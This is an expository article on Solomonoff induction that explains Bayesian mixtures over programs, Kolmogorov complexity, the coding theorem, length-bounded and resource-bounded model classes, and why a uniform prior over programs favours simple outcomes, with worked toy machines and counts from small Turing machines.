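# Bounded and unbounded model classes in universal prediction, and why a uniform prior over programs favours simple outcomes

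## What do universal prediction, model classes and program length mean?

Universal prediction, often called Solomonoff induction, is part of algorithmic information theory, which measures information by program length. It addresses a general problem, which is how to assign a probability to each possible next symbol given the beginning of a sequence. Every program that could have produced the data counts as a hypothesis and has a weight, and the prediction is the weighted average of the predictions from all these hypotheses. Bayesian philosophers and machine learning researchers mostly hold that any method of prediction rests on restrictive assumptions, which suit some circumstances and fail in others. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, describes the theory as the one approach that promises a way around this limitation, but argues that it does not provide one.

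Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin founded the field independently in the 1960s. Solomonoff wanted a method of prediction. In *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I* (1964), he based the prior probability of a sequence on the lengths of the inputs that make a universal Turing machine print it, though he admits in the abstract that the paper has few rigorous results. *Three Approaches to the Quantitative Definition of Information* (Kolmogorov, 1968), the English version of a 1965 Russian paper, added an algorithmic definition of information to the combinatorial and probabilistic ones. Chaitin's paper followed in 1969. Around 1970 Leonid Levin, a student of Kolmogorov, fixed a flaw in Solomonoff's definition and made the theory rigorous.

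### Predicting one bit at a time

The data are a string of bits, x, that grows by one bit per round. After N bits, the predictor assigns a probability to the next bit being 1, and then that bit arrives. Bits are enough because a code can turn any finite alphabet of observations into 0s and 1s. Restricting the data to sequences also loses little generality. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) point out in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* that classification, regression and questions such as whether the next raven will be black can be rephrased as questions about how a sequence continues.

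A model is a probability distribution over infinite binary sequences. It gives every finite string x a probability μ(x), the probability that the sequence begins with x. The empty string has probability 1, and μ(x0) + μ(x1) = μ(x), where x0 and x1 are x followed by a 0 or a 1. After x, the model gives a 1 the probability μ(x1)/μ(x). Under the uniform measure, the distribution of fair coin flips, every string of length n has probability $2^{-n}$. A deterministic model puts all its probability on a single infinite sequence.

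Someone who does not know which model is right can average over several. The model class is the set of models that get a positive weight, and the Bayesian mixture is their weighted average:

$$\xi(x) = \sum_i w_i\,\mu_i(x)$$

The weights $w_i$ are positive and add up to at most 1. The class can be infinite as long as it is countable, meaning that its members can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on with none left out. After each bit, the predictor multiplies each model's weight by the probability that model gave to the bit, then rescales the weights to add up to 1.

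Suppose we have three models: a fair coin, a biased coin that lands on 1 with probability 3/4, and the rule "always 1". Their starting weights are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, and the data are the sequence 11110.

| Bits seen | Weight of fair coin | Weight of biased coin | Weight of "always 1" | Mixture's probability that the next bit is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.75 |
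| 11 | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.81 |
| 111 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.86 |
| 1111 | 0.09 | 0.22 | 0.69 | 0.90 |
| 11110 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0 | 0.64 |

Four 1s in a row move most of the weight to the deterministic rule. A single 0 then permanently eliminates that rule, because the rule gave a 0 no probability. The biased coin ends with slightly more weight than the fair one, although it started with half as much.

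The usual score in this theory is log loss. A predictor that gave probability p to the bit that arrived loses $-\log_2 p$ bits. This loss is one bit when p is 1/2, close to zero when p is close to 1, and infinite when p is 0. Because the successive predictions multiply to the probability of the whole string, the total loss of a model μ on x is $-\log_2 \mu(x)$. On 11110 the mixture loses 4.82 bits, 3.35 of them on the final 0, while the fair coin loses 5 bits and the biased coin loses 3.66.

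A sum of non-negative terms is at least as large as any one of them, so $\xi(x) \ge w_i\,\mu_i(x)$ for every model in the class and every string. This property is called dominance. The biased coin gives 11110 a probability of 0.079, so the mixture must give it at least a quarter of that, about 0.020, and it gives 0.035. The mixture's regret, its extra loss compared with $\mu_i$, is therefore at most $-\log_2 w_i$ bits, which is 2 bits for the biased coin.

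The weights sum to 1, so adding a model to the class leaves less weight for the others. Rathmanner and Hutter therefore recommend choosing the smallest class that contains the true process. They add that a general theory of induction can exclude essentially no conceivable hypothesis, so its class has to be very large. If the class is infinite, the weights cannot all be equal, because infinitely many equal positive weights add up to more than 1.

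### Programs and their lengths

In universal prediction, "all models" means all the models that a Turing machine can compute. A Turing machine is an idealised computer with a finite table of rules and an unlimited tape, on which a head reads and writes one symbol at a time. According to the Church–Turing thesis, such machines can compute whatever a person could compute by following a fixed procedure. A universal Turing machine can run any program written for any other Turing machine if its input includes a description of that machine. An ordinary computer would be universal if its memory had no limit. Each Turing machine has a finite description, so the machines form a countable list, and so do the models they can compute.

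A program is a string of bits on the machine's input tape. Comparing program lengths makes sense only if it is clear where each program ends. A prefix machine reads its input from left to right without backing up, and its program is the part it has read when it halts. No program can therefore be the beginning of another, which is what "prefix-free" means. For example, the strings 0, 10, 110 and 111 form a prefix-free set. A series of coin flips can start with at most one of them, so their probabilities, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, cannot add up to more than 1. The same holds for any prefix-free set, by Kraft's inequality, so $2^{-\text{length}}$ can serve as a program's weight.

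The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x on a fixed universal machine. Rathmanner and Hutter compare a thousand 9s in a row with a thousand random digits. A one-line loop prints the 9s, but a program for the random digits has to contain them. Most strings are like the random digits. There are several versions of K, and most of them agree up to a term that grows with the logarithm of the string's length (Hutter, 2007, *Algorithmic Information Theory*).

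A string is a simple outcome if a short program can print it, however the string was actually produced. If a program of a million lines runs for a week and then prints a thousand 9s, the outcome is still simple, because a short program could print the same string.

Different universal machines give different values of K(x), but the difference has a limit. Let U and V be two universal machines, and let I be a program that makes V interpret programs for U. Putting I in front of the shortest U-program for x gives a V-program for x, and hence

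$$K_V(x) \le K_U(x) + \ell(I)$$

where ℓ(I) is the length of I. An interpreter in the other direction gives the converse. Neither interpreter depends on x, so a change of machine changes K by at most a constant. This is the invariance theorem, whose statement and proof many regard, according to Hutter, as the birth of the field.

If two machines are fixed in advance, the difference between the complexities they assign to a string becomes negligible relative to the string's length as strings get longer. But if the string is fixed first and the machines are picked afterwards, the difference can be, in Sterkenburg's words, "literally anything". Rathmanner and Hutter accept that for any string, some universal machine gives it a complexity of 1. They regard such machines as unnatural, but admit that nobody has a rigorous definition of a natural one.

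### The Solomonoff prior

The sequences in a prediction problem continue indefinitely, but a prefix machine halts, so the theory uses monotone machines. In Wood, Sunehag and Hutter (2011), *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors*, a monotone machine has a one-way read-only input tape, a one-way write-only output tape and a two-way work tape. It never erases an output bit, so we can ask whether its output begins with a string x even if the machine never stops.

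The Solomonoff prior M(x) is the probability that the output of a universal monotone machine U begins with x when its input tape contains the results of fair coin flips instead of a program someone wrote.

One can also write M(x) as a sum. As *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence* explains, a minimal program for x is the input to the left of the reading head at the moment when U writes the last bit of x. Any further input is irrelevant to x. The flips start with a particular program p with probability $2^{-\ell(p)}$, and no minimal program for x is the beginning of another, so the probabilities add:

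$$M(x) = \sum_{p\ \text{minimal for}\ x} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

A toy machine, though far from universal, shows the arithmetic. If the first input bit is 0, it writes 0s forever. If the input starts with 10, it writes 01 and then keeps running without writing more. If the input starts with 11, it copies the remaining input to the output. Output that begins with 00 has two minimal programs, 0 and 1100, so its probability is 1/2 + 1/16 = 9/16. For 01 the minimal programs are 10 and 1101, which gives 1/4 + 1/16 = 5/16. Output that begins with 10 or 11 can only come from copying, with probability 1/16 each.

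On a universal machine this process amounts to a Bayesian mixture. Every program that yields output on U consists of a code ⟨T⟩ for some monotone machine T, followed by input for T. The first flips pick out T, with probability $2^{-\ell(\langle T\rangle)}$, and the later flips become random input for T. Write $\lambda_T(x)$ for the probability that T, fed with coin flips, produces output beginning with x. Then

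$$M(x) = \sum_T 2^{-\ell(\langle T\rangle)}\,\lambda_T(x)$$

Each machine here is a model, and a machine with a 100-bit code has weight $2^{-100}$. Wood and colleagues proved that the two constructions define exactly the same set of priors, ignoring the empty string; earlier authors had shown only that they agree up to a constant factor. Dominance also holds, and *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (2026) states it as $M(x) \ge 2^{-\ell(\langle T\rangle)}\lambda_T(x)$. The class therefore includes probabilistic models even though every program is deterministic, because the input is random.

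M is a semimeasure, which is not quite a probability distribution because its probabilities may add up to less than they should. The toy machine's output begins with 01 with probability 5/16, but with 010 and 011 with probability only 1/32 each. The remaining 1/4 comes from the program 10, which outputs nothing more after 01. For every string x, a universal machine has programs that output x "neither followed by 0 nor 1", as *On the Existence and Convergence Computable Universal Priors* puts it, so M(x0) + M(x1) is less than M(x).

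Wood and colleagues showed that the gap never disappears. As a share of M(x), it is at least $c\,2^{-K(n)}$, where n is the length of x and c is a positive constant. Their proof wraps any program that produces x in a short program that runs it until n bits have appeared and then stops. Solomonoff proposed rescaling the predictions to get a proper probability measure, and *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) also discusses this normalised version. M is lower semicomputable: a computer can run all programs side by side and add each one's share when x appears, so its estimate rises towards M(x), though nobody can tell how much is still missing. The drawback of rescaling is that the estimates can then go down as well as up.

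### Three kinds of bound

M includes programs of every length. Any more restricted class is called bounded, a term that covers largely unrelated restrictions.

One of them is a cap on program length. The length-bounded class contains the programs of at most L bits, and it is finite because there are fewer than $2^{L+1}$ such strings. It has no limit on running time. For example, a program that plays perfect chess by searching every line to the end of the game is short, because the rules and the search take little space to write down. But it would take far too long to run, since there are more possible games than atoms in the universe, as Rathmanner and Hutter remark. Some short programs even run for ever without writing another bit, and no general method identifies them all.

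A cap on running time or memory gives a resource-bounded class, and the perfect chess player drops out. According to Sterkenburg, people who approximate M usually limit the number of computation steps. Levin's time-bounded complexity charges for time where a cap would forbid it:

$$Kt(x) = \min_p \{\ell(p) + \log_2 \text{time}(p) : U(p) = x\}$$

Each doubling of the running time counts as much as one more bit of program length. Unlike the chess-playing program, a program that prints a stored table of a million random bits is very long but runs very quickly.

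A model class can also be restricted to a named family, such as the Markov chains of order k, in which the probability of the next bit depends only on the last k bits. Rathmanner and Hutter single out context tree weighting, an algorithm that mixes over all prediction suffix trees up to a depth d. The number of trees grows double exponentially with d, but the algorithm computes the exact mixture efficiently because the trees share so much structure. Such a family limits a model's form but may not limit the length of its program. Even a biased coin needs a program of more than 3,000 bits if its bias has a thousand random decimal digits. Conversely, a short program can compute the binary digits of π, but no Markov chain of finite order generates them with certainty.

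Whatever the bound, the process that generates the data may lie outside the class, which statisticians call misspecification. An unbounded class makes this less likely, but gives programs smaller weights to cover the larger class. So one question is what a predictor or decision maker gains or loses by considering all programs instead of only those up to a bound L, and how the answer changes with L and the number N of observed bits.

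The other question is about the weights. A fair coin gives all programs of the same length equal probability, yet M gives high probability to strings with short programs. Rathmanner and Hutter, who derive M from equal weights on all programs of a given length, call this "a fundamental justification for Occam's razor", the maxim that one should prefer the simpler explanation. Sterkenburg doubts that the theory needs the preference for simplicity, since its guarantees follow from dominance alone. The dispute depends on whether a prior that treats all programs alike favours simple outcomes because more programs produce them, and on how much such a preference would support the razor.

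## Does a uniform prior over programs still favour simple outcomes?

Infinitely many programs cannot all have the same positive probability, so treating them equally requires taking a limit. The procedure is to give equal probability to every program of at most L bits, calculate the probability of each outcome, and then let L grow. If the outcome probabilities converge, their limits do not depend on any particular value of L.

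Under this prior, a 30-bit program is as probable as a 3,000-bit one. A simple outcome is still far more probable than a complex one, because many more programs produce it.

### Counting the programs behind an outcome

Hutter (2010), in *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)*, gives an elementary version of the argument. He supposes that every computable universe exists and that we are equally likely to live in the universe of any given program, but the counting also works for any other sequence of observations. Hutter credits the result to Jürgen Schmidhuber. He wanted a proof that readers could follow without knowing the Solomonoff prior.

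Let x be the observed bits, and let l be the length of the shortest program whose output begins with x. Adding arbitrary bits to the end of that program gives a longer program for x, because the machine writes x before it reaches the added bits. There are $2^{L-l}$ ways to pad the program to the cap of L bits, and almost as many ways to pad it to shorter lengths. With a cap of 100 bits, a 30-bit program has $2^{70}$ padded versions of full length, while a 50-bit program has only $2^{50}$.

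Padding shows that x has at least about $2^{L-l}$ programs. Hutter then cites a theorem of algorithmic information theory according to which there are not significantly more. If $Q_L(x)$ is the set of programs of at most L bits whose output begins with x, then

$$|Q_L(x)| \approx 2^{L-l}$$

The same count works for predictions. Suppose that y is a possible continuation of the data, and that the shortest program for x followed by y has $l_y$ bits. About $2^{L-l_y}$ of the programs that agree with the data so far go on to produce y. All of them are equally likely, so the probability of y is their share:

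$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{|Q_L(xy)|}{|Q_L(x)|} \approx \frac{2^{L-l_y}}{2^{L-l}} = 2^{-(l_y-l)}$$

The length cap L cancels when two outcomes are compared, so the most probable continuation is approximately the one that adds the fewest bits to the shortest program. If two outcomes have shortest programs of 30 and 50 bits, the odds are $2^{20}$, or about a million to one, in favour of the first. With a cap of 100 bits, about $2^{70}$ programs produce the first outcome and about $2^{50}$ produce the second. With a cap of 1,000 bits, the counts are about $2^{970}$ and $2^{950}$, but the ratio is the same.

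Almost all the programs in these counts are about as long as the cap allows. Of all programs with at most 1,000 bits, more than half have exactly 1,000, and fewer than one in a thousand has 990 or fewer. Hutter points out that uniform sampling has no built-in bias towards simple models, and has "a huge bias towards large models". A long program can still produce a simple outcome, because most of its bits may have no effect on the output. Uniform sampling therefore favours outcomes that a short program could produce, even though the sampled program is probably long.

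### Why complex outcomes do not catch up

Padding gives only a minimum number of programs for each outcome, which is not enough to show that one outcome has more programs than another. With a cap of 100 bits, an outcome whose shortest program has 50 bits has at least $2^{50}$ programs, but it might have many more if unrelated 90-bit programs also print it. If it had $2^{70}$ programs, it would be as probable as the outcome with the 30-bit program. The argument therefore also needs an upper bound on the number of programs.

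The bound holds because an outcome with very many long programs always has a short one as well. *Low Temperature Solomonoff Induction*, an online essay about the weights in the Solomonoff prior, shows why with an example from physics. The laws of electromagnetism allow many equivalent descriptions, and a straightforward simulation has to pick one by setting a large block of bits. Suppose that 10 percent of all settings lead to the same output. A program can then avoid storing the block by looping through every setting, tallying the outputs, sorting them by frequency and printing the one at a given position in the list. No more than ten outputs can each have a 10 percent share, so the position takes at most four bits. The loop and the sorting add a fixed number of bits, however large the block is. The program would take extremely long to run, but running time does not count towards Kolmogorov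 complexity.

The general proof is similar. Suppose a prefix machine fed with coin flips prints x and halts with probability at least $2^{-k}$. We can run all programs in parallel and list each output once the programs that have printed it reach a combined probability of $2^{-k}$. The probabilities of different outputs add up to at most 1, so the list has at most $2^k$ entries, and k bits are enough to give x's position in it. A program that finds x this way also has to contain the value of k, which takes roughly $2\log_2 k$ bits. So x has a program of about $k + 2\log_2 k$ bits plus a constant.

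Levin proved a sharper version without the logarithmic term, and Chaitin found it independently. This is the coding theorem, which *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* states as

$$-\log_2 m(x) \;\le\; K(x) \;\le\; -\log_2 m(x) + O(1)$$

Here m(x) is the probability that the machine prints x and halts, and O(1) is a constant that depends on the machine but not on x. If the constant is c bits, all the programs for x together have at most $2^c$ times the weight of the shortest one. The odds of $2^{20}$ in the example above could then lie between $2^{20-c}$ and $2^{20+c}$. A constant of 3 bits would make little difference, but 20 bits could cancel the advantage.

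This version of the theorem covers programs that print x and halt. In sequence prediction, x is only the beginning of the output, and the proof fails because the outcomes overlap. The strings 0, 00 and 000 can all have a probability close to 1/2, so a list of probable beginnings can have more than $2^k$ entries. Restricting the list to strings of one length n solves this, but the program must then also contain n, which takes about $\log_2 n$ bits.

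Levin conjectured that a constant would be enough here too, but Péter Gács proved that no constant bounds the gap between l and $-\log_2 M(x)$ on monotone machines, as *Sequence Prediction based on Monotone Complexity* also notes. *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* gives a slightly weaker bound that does hold, where the extra term is the length of a shortest program for $-\log_2 M(x)$, rounded to an integer. For a string with a probability of $2^{-1000}$, this term is around ten bits plus a constant. According to Hutter, the gap is constant for most strings, and only some need the logarithmic term.

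Even where the approximation is good, $2^{-l}$ is not a probability. *Sequential Predictions based on Algorithmic Complexity* considers a predictor that uses only the shortest program for each string. Suppose the data are a thousand 0s and the shortest program for them prints 0s forever. That program also produces one more 0, so $l_y = l$ and the formula gives the next 0 a probability of 1. Some longer program prints the thousand 0s and then a 1, so the formula also gives a 1 a positive probability, and the two add up to more than 1. If l grows more slowly than the data, this happens at most steps. The full count avoids the problem, since no program can continue x with both a 0 and a 1.

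Hutter also notes that, besides the roughly $2^{L-l}$ programs that agree with the shortest one about the future, nearly as many fit the data and then do something completely different. These don't harm predictions based on the full count, which already includes them in the right proportion. They could in theory mislead someone who relies only on the shortest program, though Hutter thinks this seldom matters in practice.

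### A machine with 32 programs

An example small enough to work through by hand is a machine with 5-bit programs and 4-bit outputs. If the first bit of a program is 0, the machine writes the second bit four times and ignores the last three. If the first bit is 1, it copies the remaining four bits to the output. The machine has 32 possible programs, all equally likely.

| Output | Programs that repeat a bit | Programs that copy | Total | Probability |
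|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0000 | 8 | 1 | 9 | 9/32 |
| 1111 | 8 | 1 | 9 | 9/32 |
| each of the other 14 strings | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1/32 |

The eight repeating programs for 0000 run from 00000 to 00111. Each is the 2-bit program 00 followed by three bits of padding. The ninth program for 0000 is 10000, which copies its last four bits. The string 0001 has only one program, 10001, with no padding. The shortest programs for 0000 and 0001 have 2 and 5 bits, so Hutter's approximation gives odds of $2^3$, or 8 to 1. The exact odds are 9 to 1 because the copying program also produces 0000.

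Now suppose that the output appears one bit at a time and the first three bits are 000. The chance that the next bit is 0 is 1/2 at the start, 12/16 (3/4) after one 0, and 10/12 (5/6) after two. After three, ten programs are still possible, nine for 0000 and one for 0001, so the chance is 9/10. If all 16 outputs were equally likely, the chance would be 1/2 at every step, and the predictor would learn nothing from the data. Hutter uses this contrast between a uniform distribution over programs and one over outcomes against the "no free lunch" theorems, which show that all methods do equally well on average if every possible outcome is equally likely.

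If the data begin with 01, only copying programs are left, so each later bit has a 1/2 chance of being 0. The 32 programs therefore amount to a Bayesian mixture of three models: "always 0" with weight 1/4, "always 1" with weight 1/4, and a fair coin with weight 1/2. The mixture gives 0000 a probability of 1/4 + 1/2 × 1/16, which is 9/32 again.

The effect grows quickly with the length of the output. A version of this machine with 20-bit outputs has 21-bit programs, of which $2^{19} + 1$, or 524,289, print twenty 0s. Each non-constant string still has only one program. After nineteen 0s in a row, the odds on another 0 are 524,289 to 1.

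But half of the programs still copy, however long the output is, and what they print usually has no pattern. A randomly chosen program on this machine is therefore about as likely to print a patternless string as a constant one. The prior makes each simple outcome much more probable than each complex one, but the outcome won't necessarily be simple in most cases, because there are so many complex outcomes that together they can have a large share of the probability.

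*Low Temperature Solomonoff Induction* explains in this way why a fair coin is a simple hypothesis, although most sequences of coin flips have no short program. Each sequence needs a long input, but all these inputs begin with the same short instruction to copy, and together they take up a large part of the space of programs. *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* calls programs that treat the rest of their input as random bits "samplers", and distinguishes them from programs that compute one fixed output.

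### From the count to the Solomonoff prior

We can also work out the table above without listing all 32 programs. The minimal programs for 0000 are 00 and 10000, which are 2 and 5 bits long. Adding $2^{-2}$ and $2^{-5}$ gives 9/32, as counting does.

The reason is that exactly one quarter of all 5-bit strings begin with 00. On any monotone machine, a fraction $2^{-\ell(p)}$ of all L-bit strings begins with a given program p, provided that p has no more than L bits. No minimal program for x is the beginning of another, so none of these groups of strings overlap. The share of L-bit programs whose output begins with x is therefore

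$$a_L(x) = \sum_{\substack{p\ \text{minimal for}\ x \\ \ell(p)\le L}} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

Raising L can add minimal programs but never removes any, so $a_L(x)$ rises towards the sum over all minimal programs, which is M(x). The Solomonoff prior is thus the limit of a uniform distribution over programs as L grows. This equality is exact and does not depend on the coding theorem, which is needed only to replace the sum with its largest term, the one from the shortest program.

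The coin flips in the definition of M give the same limit. Flipping a coin L times draws an L-bit program uniformly, and letting L grow to infinity makes the sequence of flips endless.

Hutter mentions that Solomonoff's 1964 definition used programs of exactly L bits rather than at most L bits. This makes no difference in the limit. About half of the programs of at most L bits have exactly L bits, a quarter have L − 1, an eighth have L − 2, and so on. As L grows, almost all of the average comes from long programs, for which the share is already close to M(x).

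Sterkenburg quotes a passage from Solomonoff's 1964 paper that assigns high prior probabilities to strings with "short and/or numerous" descriptions. The equality shows how these two properties are related. A short description corresponds to many longer ones, and by the coding theorem, an outcome with many long descriptions also has a short one, up to the error terms above.

The input can also come from flips of a biased coin. *A generalized characterization of algorithmic probability* (2015) proves that any computable distribution over infinite input sequences will work, as long as it gives no single sequence a positive probability. For every lower semicomputable semimeasure, some monotone machine turns input from that distribution into exactly that semimeasure. Some machine therefore produces M from biased coin flips, so what counts as treating all programs alike depends partly on the machine.

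### Does the Solomonoff prior count simplicity twice?

If simple outcomes already have more programs, a prior that also gives short programs more weight seems to reward simplicity twice. Lucius Bushnaq raised this question online in *Does the Solomonoff Prior Double-Count Simplicity?* His example is a video of a whirlpool, coded as a string of bits. Suppose a program of 1,000 bits predicts one continuation and a program of 2,000 bits predicts another. Adding 1,000 bits of dead code, which the machine never executes, lengthens the first program to about 2,000 bits. There are $2^{1000}$ ways to choose those extra bits, so the first prediction has roughly $2^{1000}$ times as many programs of that length as the second, even without a length penalty.

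The length penalty applies to the padded copies as well, and this resolves the puzzle. Suppose that marking the dead code takes g extra bits. Each copy then has 2,000 + g bits and a weight of $2^{-2000-g}$. All $2^{1000}$ copies together weigh $2^{-1000-g}$, which raises the total for the prediction from $2^{-1000}$ to

$$2^{-1000}\,(1 + 2^{-g})$$

If the marker takes 8 bits, the copies add 0.4 percent. Including dead code of every other length hardly changes this. The machine must be able to detect where the dead code ends, so the possible blocks form a prefix-free set, and by Kraft's inequality their weights add up to at most 1. If $g$ is the length of the marker alone and the blocks carry their own end signals, copies of all lengths therefore multiply the program's total weight by at most $1 + 2^{-g}$. Another reply to Bushnaq notes that the 2,000-bit program has padded copies too. Its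 total rises by the same factor, so the ratio between the two predictions stays at $2^{1000}$.

Dead code of this kind is part of the program, because the machine reads through it. The padding in Hutter's count consists of bits that the machine has not read when it finishes writing x, and the definition of M excludes programs with such padding from the sum. In *Three Kinds of Probabilistic Induction*, Solomonoff (2003) admits a program for x only if dropping its last bit would leave a program that no longer produces x, a condition he includes "to prevent double counting". In *Algorithmic Probability, Heuristic Programming and AGI*, he calls the programs that pass this test minimal and all others redundant.

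Without the condition, the sum would be infinite. A minimal program of 1,000 bits has two extensions of 1,001 bits, each with half its weight, four extensions of 1,002 bits, each with a quarter of its weight, and so on, so every additional length would contribute another $2^{-1000}$. Counting all the padded programs equally gives the same result as counting only the minimal ones and weighting them by $2^{-\text{length}}$. Solomonoff's definition avoids the error of counting all the padded programs and also weighting them by length.

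Bushnaq also proposed a prior that is uniform over all programs of up to $10^{90}$ bytes and asked whether it would behave almost like the Solomonoff prior. It would, for outcomes whose programs are much shorter than that, and a commenter agreed with him. People have argued at length about whether it is legitimate to build an exponential penalty into the prior. Bushnaq concluded that the penalty appears even when the prior is uniform, and this conclusion holds up despite the replies.

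Another commenter argued that some such penalty is unavoidable. The number of bit strings of length n doubles with each additional bit, so if a probability distribution over all programs gives equal weight to strings of the same length, the weight of each string has to fall exponentially, at least as fast as $2^{-n}$, to keep the total finite.

Bushnaq's interest in the question came from neural networks. The prior over a network's weights is usually uniform, and singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics, explains the preference for simple models by the many weight settings that implement them. *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* makes part of this connection precise. For any statistical model that meets certain computability conditions, it describes a single monotone machine that uses its random input first to pick parameter values and then to sample data. The machine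 narrows the parameters down further as the data get longer. The probability that its output begins with a given dataset equals the probability of the data averaged over the model's prior, to within a factor of $e^{\pi^2/6}$, or about 5.2.

By dominance, M gives the data at least a fixed fraction of that average. A model that fits well across a large region of its parameter space therefore has a large share of programs. This is only a lower bound, since other programs may give the same data a still higher probability.

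### Other ways of weighting programs

Instead of using the uniform distribution up to a cap, one could draw a length at random and then draw a program of that length by flipping a coin. This also treats programs of equal length alike, and Hutter says it leads to the same conclusion for any distribution over lengths that decreases more slowly than exponentially.

His condition comes from the following arithmetic. A minimal program of l bits contributes only if the drawn length is at least l, so its contribution is $2^{-l}$ multiplied by the probability of drawing such a length. If length l has probability 1/(l(l + 1)), the probability of drawing l or more is 1/l. For outcomes with shortest programs of 30 and 50 bits, the odds in favour of the simpler one then rise by a factor of only 50/30, from $2^{20}$ (about 1.0 million) to about 1.7 million.

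Now suppose that each length is half as probable as the one before, so that length l has probability $2^{-l}$. The probability of drawing a length of at least l is then $2^{-(l-1)}$, and the odds become $2^{40}$, about a trillion to one. This prior does favour simplicity twice, because short programs have more extensions and because long programs are rarely drawn.

*Low Temperature Solomonoff Induction* asks whether deliberately steepening the penalty on program length could suppress hypotheses that contain an agent with a goal, assuming these are slightly more complex than hypotheses without one. Each additional bit would divide a program's weight by 4 or 8 instead of 2. The name comes from an analogy with physics, in which the ordinary weight $2^{-\text{length}}$ corresponds to a temperature of 1 and steeper penalties correspond to lower temperatures.

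With ordinary weights, padding a program with one irrelevant bit splits it into two versions, each with half the original weight, so the total is unchanged. If each bit instead divides the weight by 4, the two versions together have only half the original weight. This is a problem because the total then depends on whether one counts them as two programs or as one.

The machine with 32 programs shows how much this can matter. If each program has a weight of $4^{-\text{length}}$, the odds of 0000 against 0001 depend on how the programs are counted. Counting 00 as one 2-bit program gives 0000 a weight of $4^{-2} + 4^{-5}$ and 0001 a weight of $4^{-5}$, so the odds are 65 to 1. Counting all the 5-bit programs separately gives weights of $9 \times 4^{-5}$ and $4^{-5}$, so the odds are 9 to 1. With ordinary weights, both ways of counting give 9 to 1.

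The steeper rule penalises probabilistic hypotheses most. For outputs of n bits, there are $2^n$ copying programs, each n + 1 bits long. Their combined weight is 1/2 for every n under the ordinary rule. Under the steeper rule it is $2^n \times 4^{-(n+1)}$, which halves with every further bit of data. The fair coin would therefore lose weight just because the sequence gets longer, while "always 0" would keep the same weight. One could prevent this by counting only the copying instruction as the program and treating the bits after it as random input that carries no penalty. But then the predictions would depend on which bits one chooses to count as part of the program.

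Changing the machine also has a larger effect. If programs for one machine need a 100-bit interpreter to run on another, the change can reduce a hypothesis's weight by a factor of $2^{100}$ under the ordinary prior, and by $2^{200}$ if each bit divides the weight by 4. At temperature 0, the extreme case, all the weight goes to the shortest program that fits the data. If the shortest program that continues the data with heads is one bit shorter than the shortest that continues it with tails, the predictor gives heads probability 1, even where the ordinary prior would give a probability close to 1/2.

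## What do counts over real machines and other mappings show?

The coding theorem contains an unknown constant, which for short outputs could be larger than the difference in complexity between a simple string and a complex one. Counting can show whether simple outputs come from more programs in practice. Researchers have counted the outputs of all Turing machines up to a certain size and sampled neural networks with random parameters.

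### Every small Turing machine

Delahaye and Zenil (2011), in *Numerical Evaluation of Algorithmic Complexity for Short Strings*, ran every Turing machine with two symbols and at most four states. The state is the machine's internal condition. Together with the symbol under the head, it determines which symbol the machine writes, which way it moves and which state comes next. A machine with n states therefore has a table of 2n entries. Each entry can hold any of 4n + 2 instructions, of which 4n continue the run and two write a symbol and halt. The number of machines is

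$$(4n+2)^{2n}$$

which is 11,019,960,576 for four states and 26,559,922,791,424 for five.

Each machine starts on a blank tape, and if it halts, its output is the stretch of tape that the head visited. Every transition table counts once, which amounts to a uniform prior over programs of a single length. Machines that never halt have no output, so the count excludes them.

No general method can tell whether a machine will halt, but for very small machines mathematicians have worked out the longest run that ends. For four-state machines, that run is 107 steps, so any that are still running after that will never halt. Delahaye and Zenil's counts are therefore exact. They found that 27.09 percent of the four-state machines halt, compared with a third of the one-state machines.

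Soler-Toscano, Zenil and colleagues (2012) extended the count to five-state machines in *Calculating Kolmogorov Complexity from the Output Frequency Distributions of Small Turing Machines*. Nobody knew the longest run for machines of this size, so they stopped every machine after 500 steps. They also used symmetries to infer some machines' results from others, and running the rest took 18 days on 25 processors. The machines that halted, again a minority, printed 99,608 different strings. The strings 0 and 1 each came from 17.5 percent of these machines, and each of the four two-bit strings came from 9.96 percent. The strings 000 and 111 each came from 2.37 percent, 010 and 101 each from 2.20 percent, and 0000 and 1111 each from 0.41 percent. Strings of at most three bits made up 93 percent of the output.

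Most of this is an effect of length, since a machine that halts early has visited few cells. A fairer test compares strings of the same length, which the four-state counts allow up to eight bits because these machines print every string up to that length.

| Length in bits | A most frequent string | A least frequent string | Ratio of frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 000 | 010 | 1.1 |
| 4 | 0000 | 0011 | 1.6 |
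| 5 | 00000 | 01110 | 3.0 |
| 6 | 000000 | 000111 | 5.6 |
| 7 | 0000000 | 0001011 | 11.6 |

The constant string comes first at every length, and its lead grows with length. At seven bits, the alternating string 0101010 comes next, ahead of 0000001. The strings 000111 and 111000 are also easy to describe, yet they tie as the rarest six-bit strings. At these lengths, a string that a person can easily describe may not be easy for a four-state machine to print.

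### Padding in the machine tables

The padding argument, in another form, explains this pattern. A five-state machine whose first instruction is to write a 1 and halt uses only one of its ten table entries. The other nine can contain anything, so there are $22^9$ such machines, about 1.2 trillion. In general, a machine that uses k entries before it halts is one of $22^{10-k}$ machines that behave identically. Each additional entry a computation needs divides the number of identical machines by 22, which corresponds to about 4.5 bits of program length.

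Using these researchers' published complexity values to confirm the counting claim would be circular. Their coding theorem method estimates K as the negative logarithm of a string's frequency, so frequent strings are simple by construction. A test needs a measure of complexity that does not come from the frequencies. In *Correspondence and Independence of Numerical Evaluations of Algorithmic Information Measures*, Soler-Toscano, Zenil and colleagues (2012) used the number of instructions that the machines need to print each string. This number agreed with the frequencies, although the frequencies also distinguished between strings that need the same number of instructions. This is the most direct support for the counting claim among the small-machine results.

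### How much the step limit matters

To find out what the 500-step limit had missed, Soler-Toscano and colleagues ran a sample of 12.3 billion five-state machines for up to 5,000 steps. Only 50 of them halted between step 500 and step 5,000, a proportion they put at fewer than 1.8 in 100 million. About 1.5 billion machines were still running at the end.

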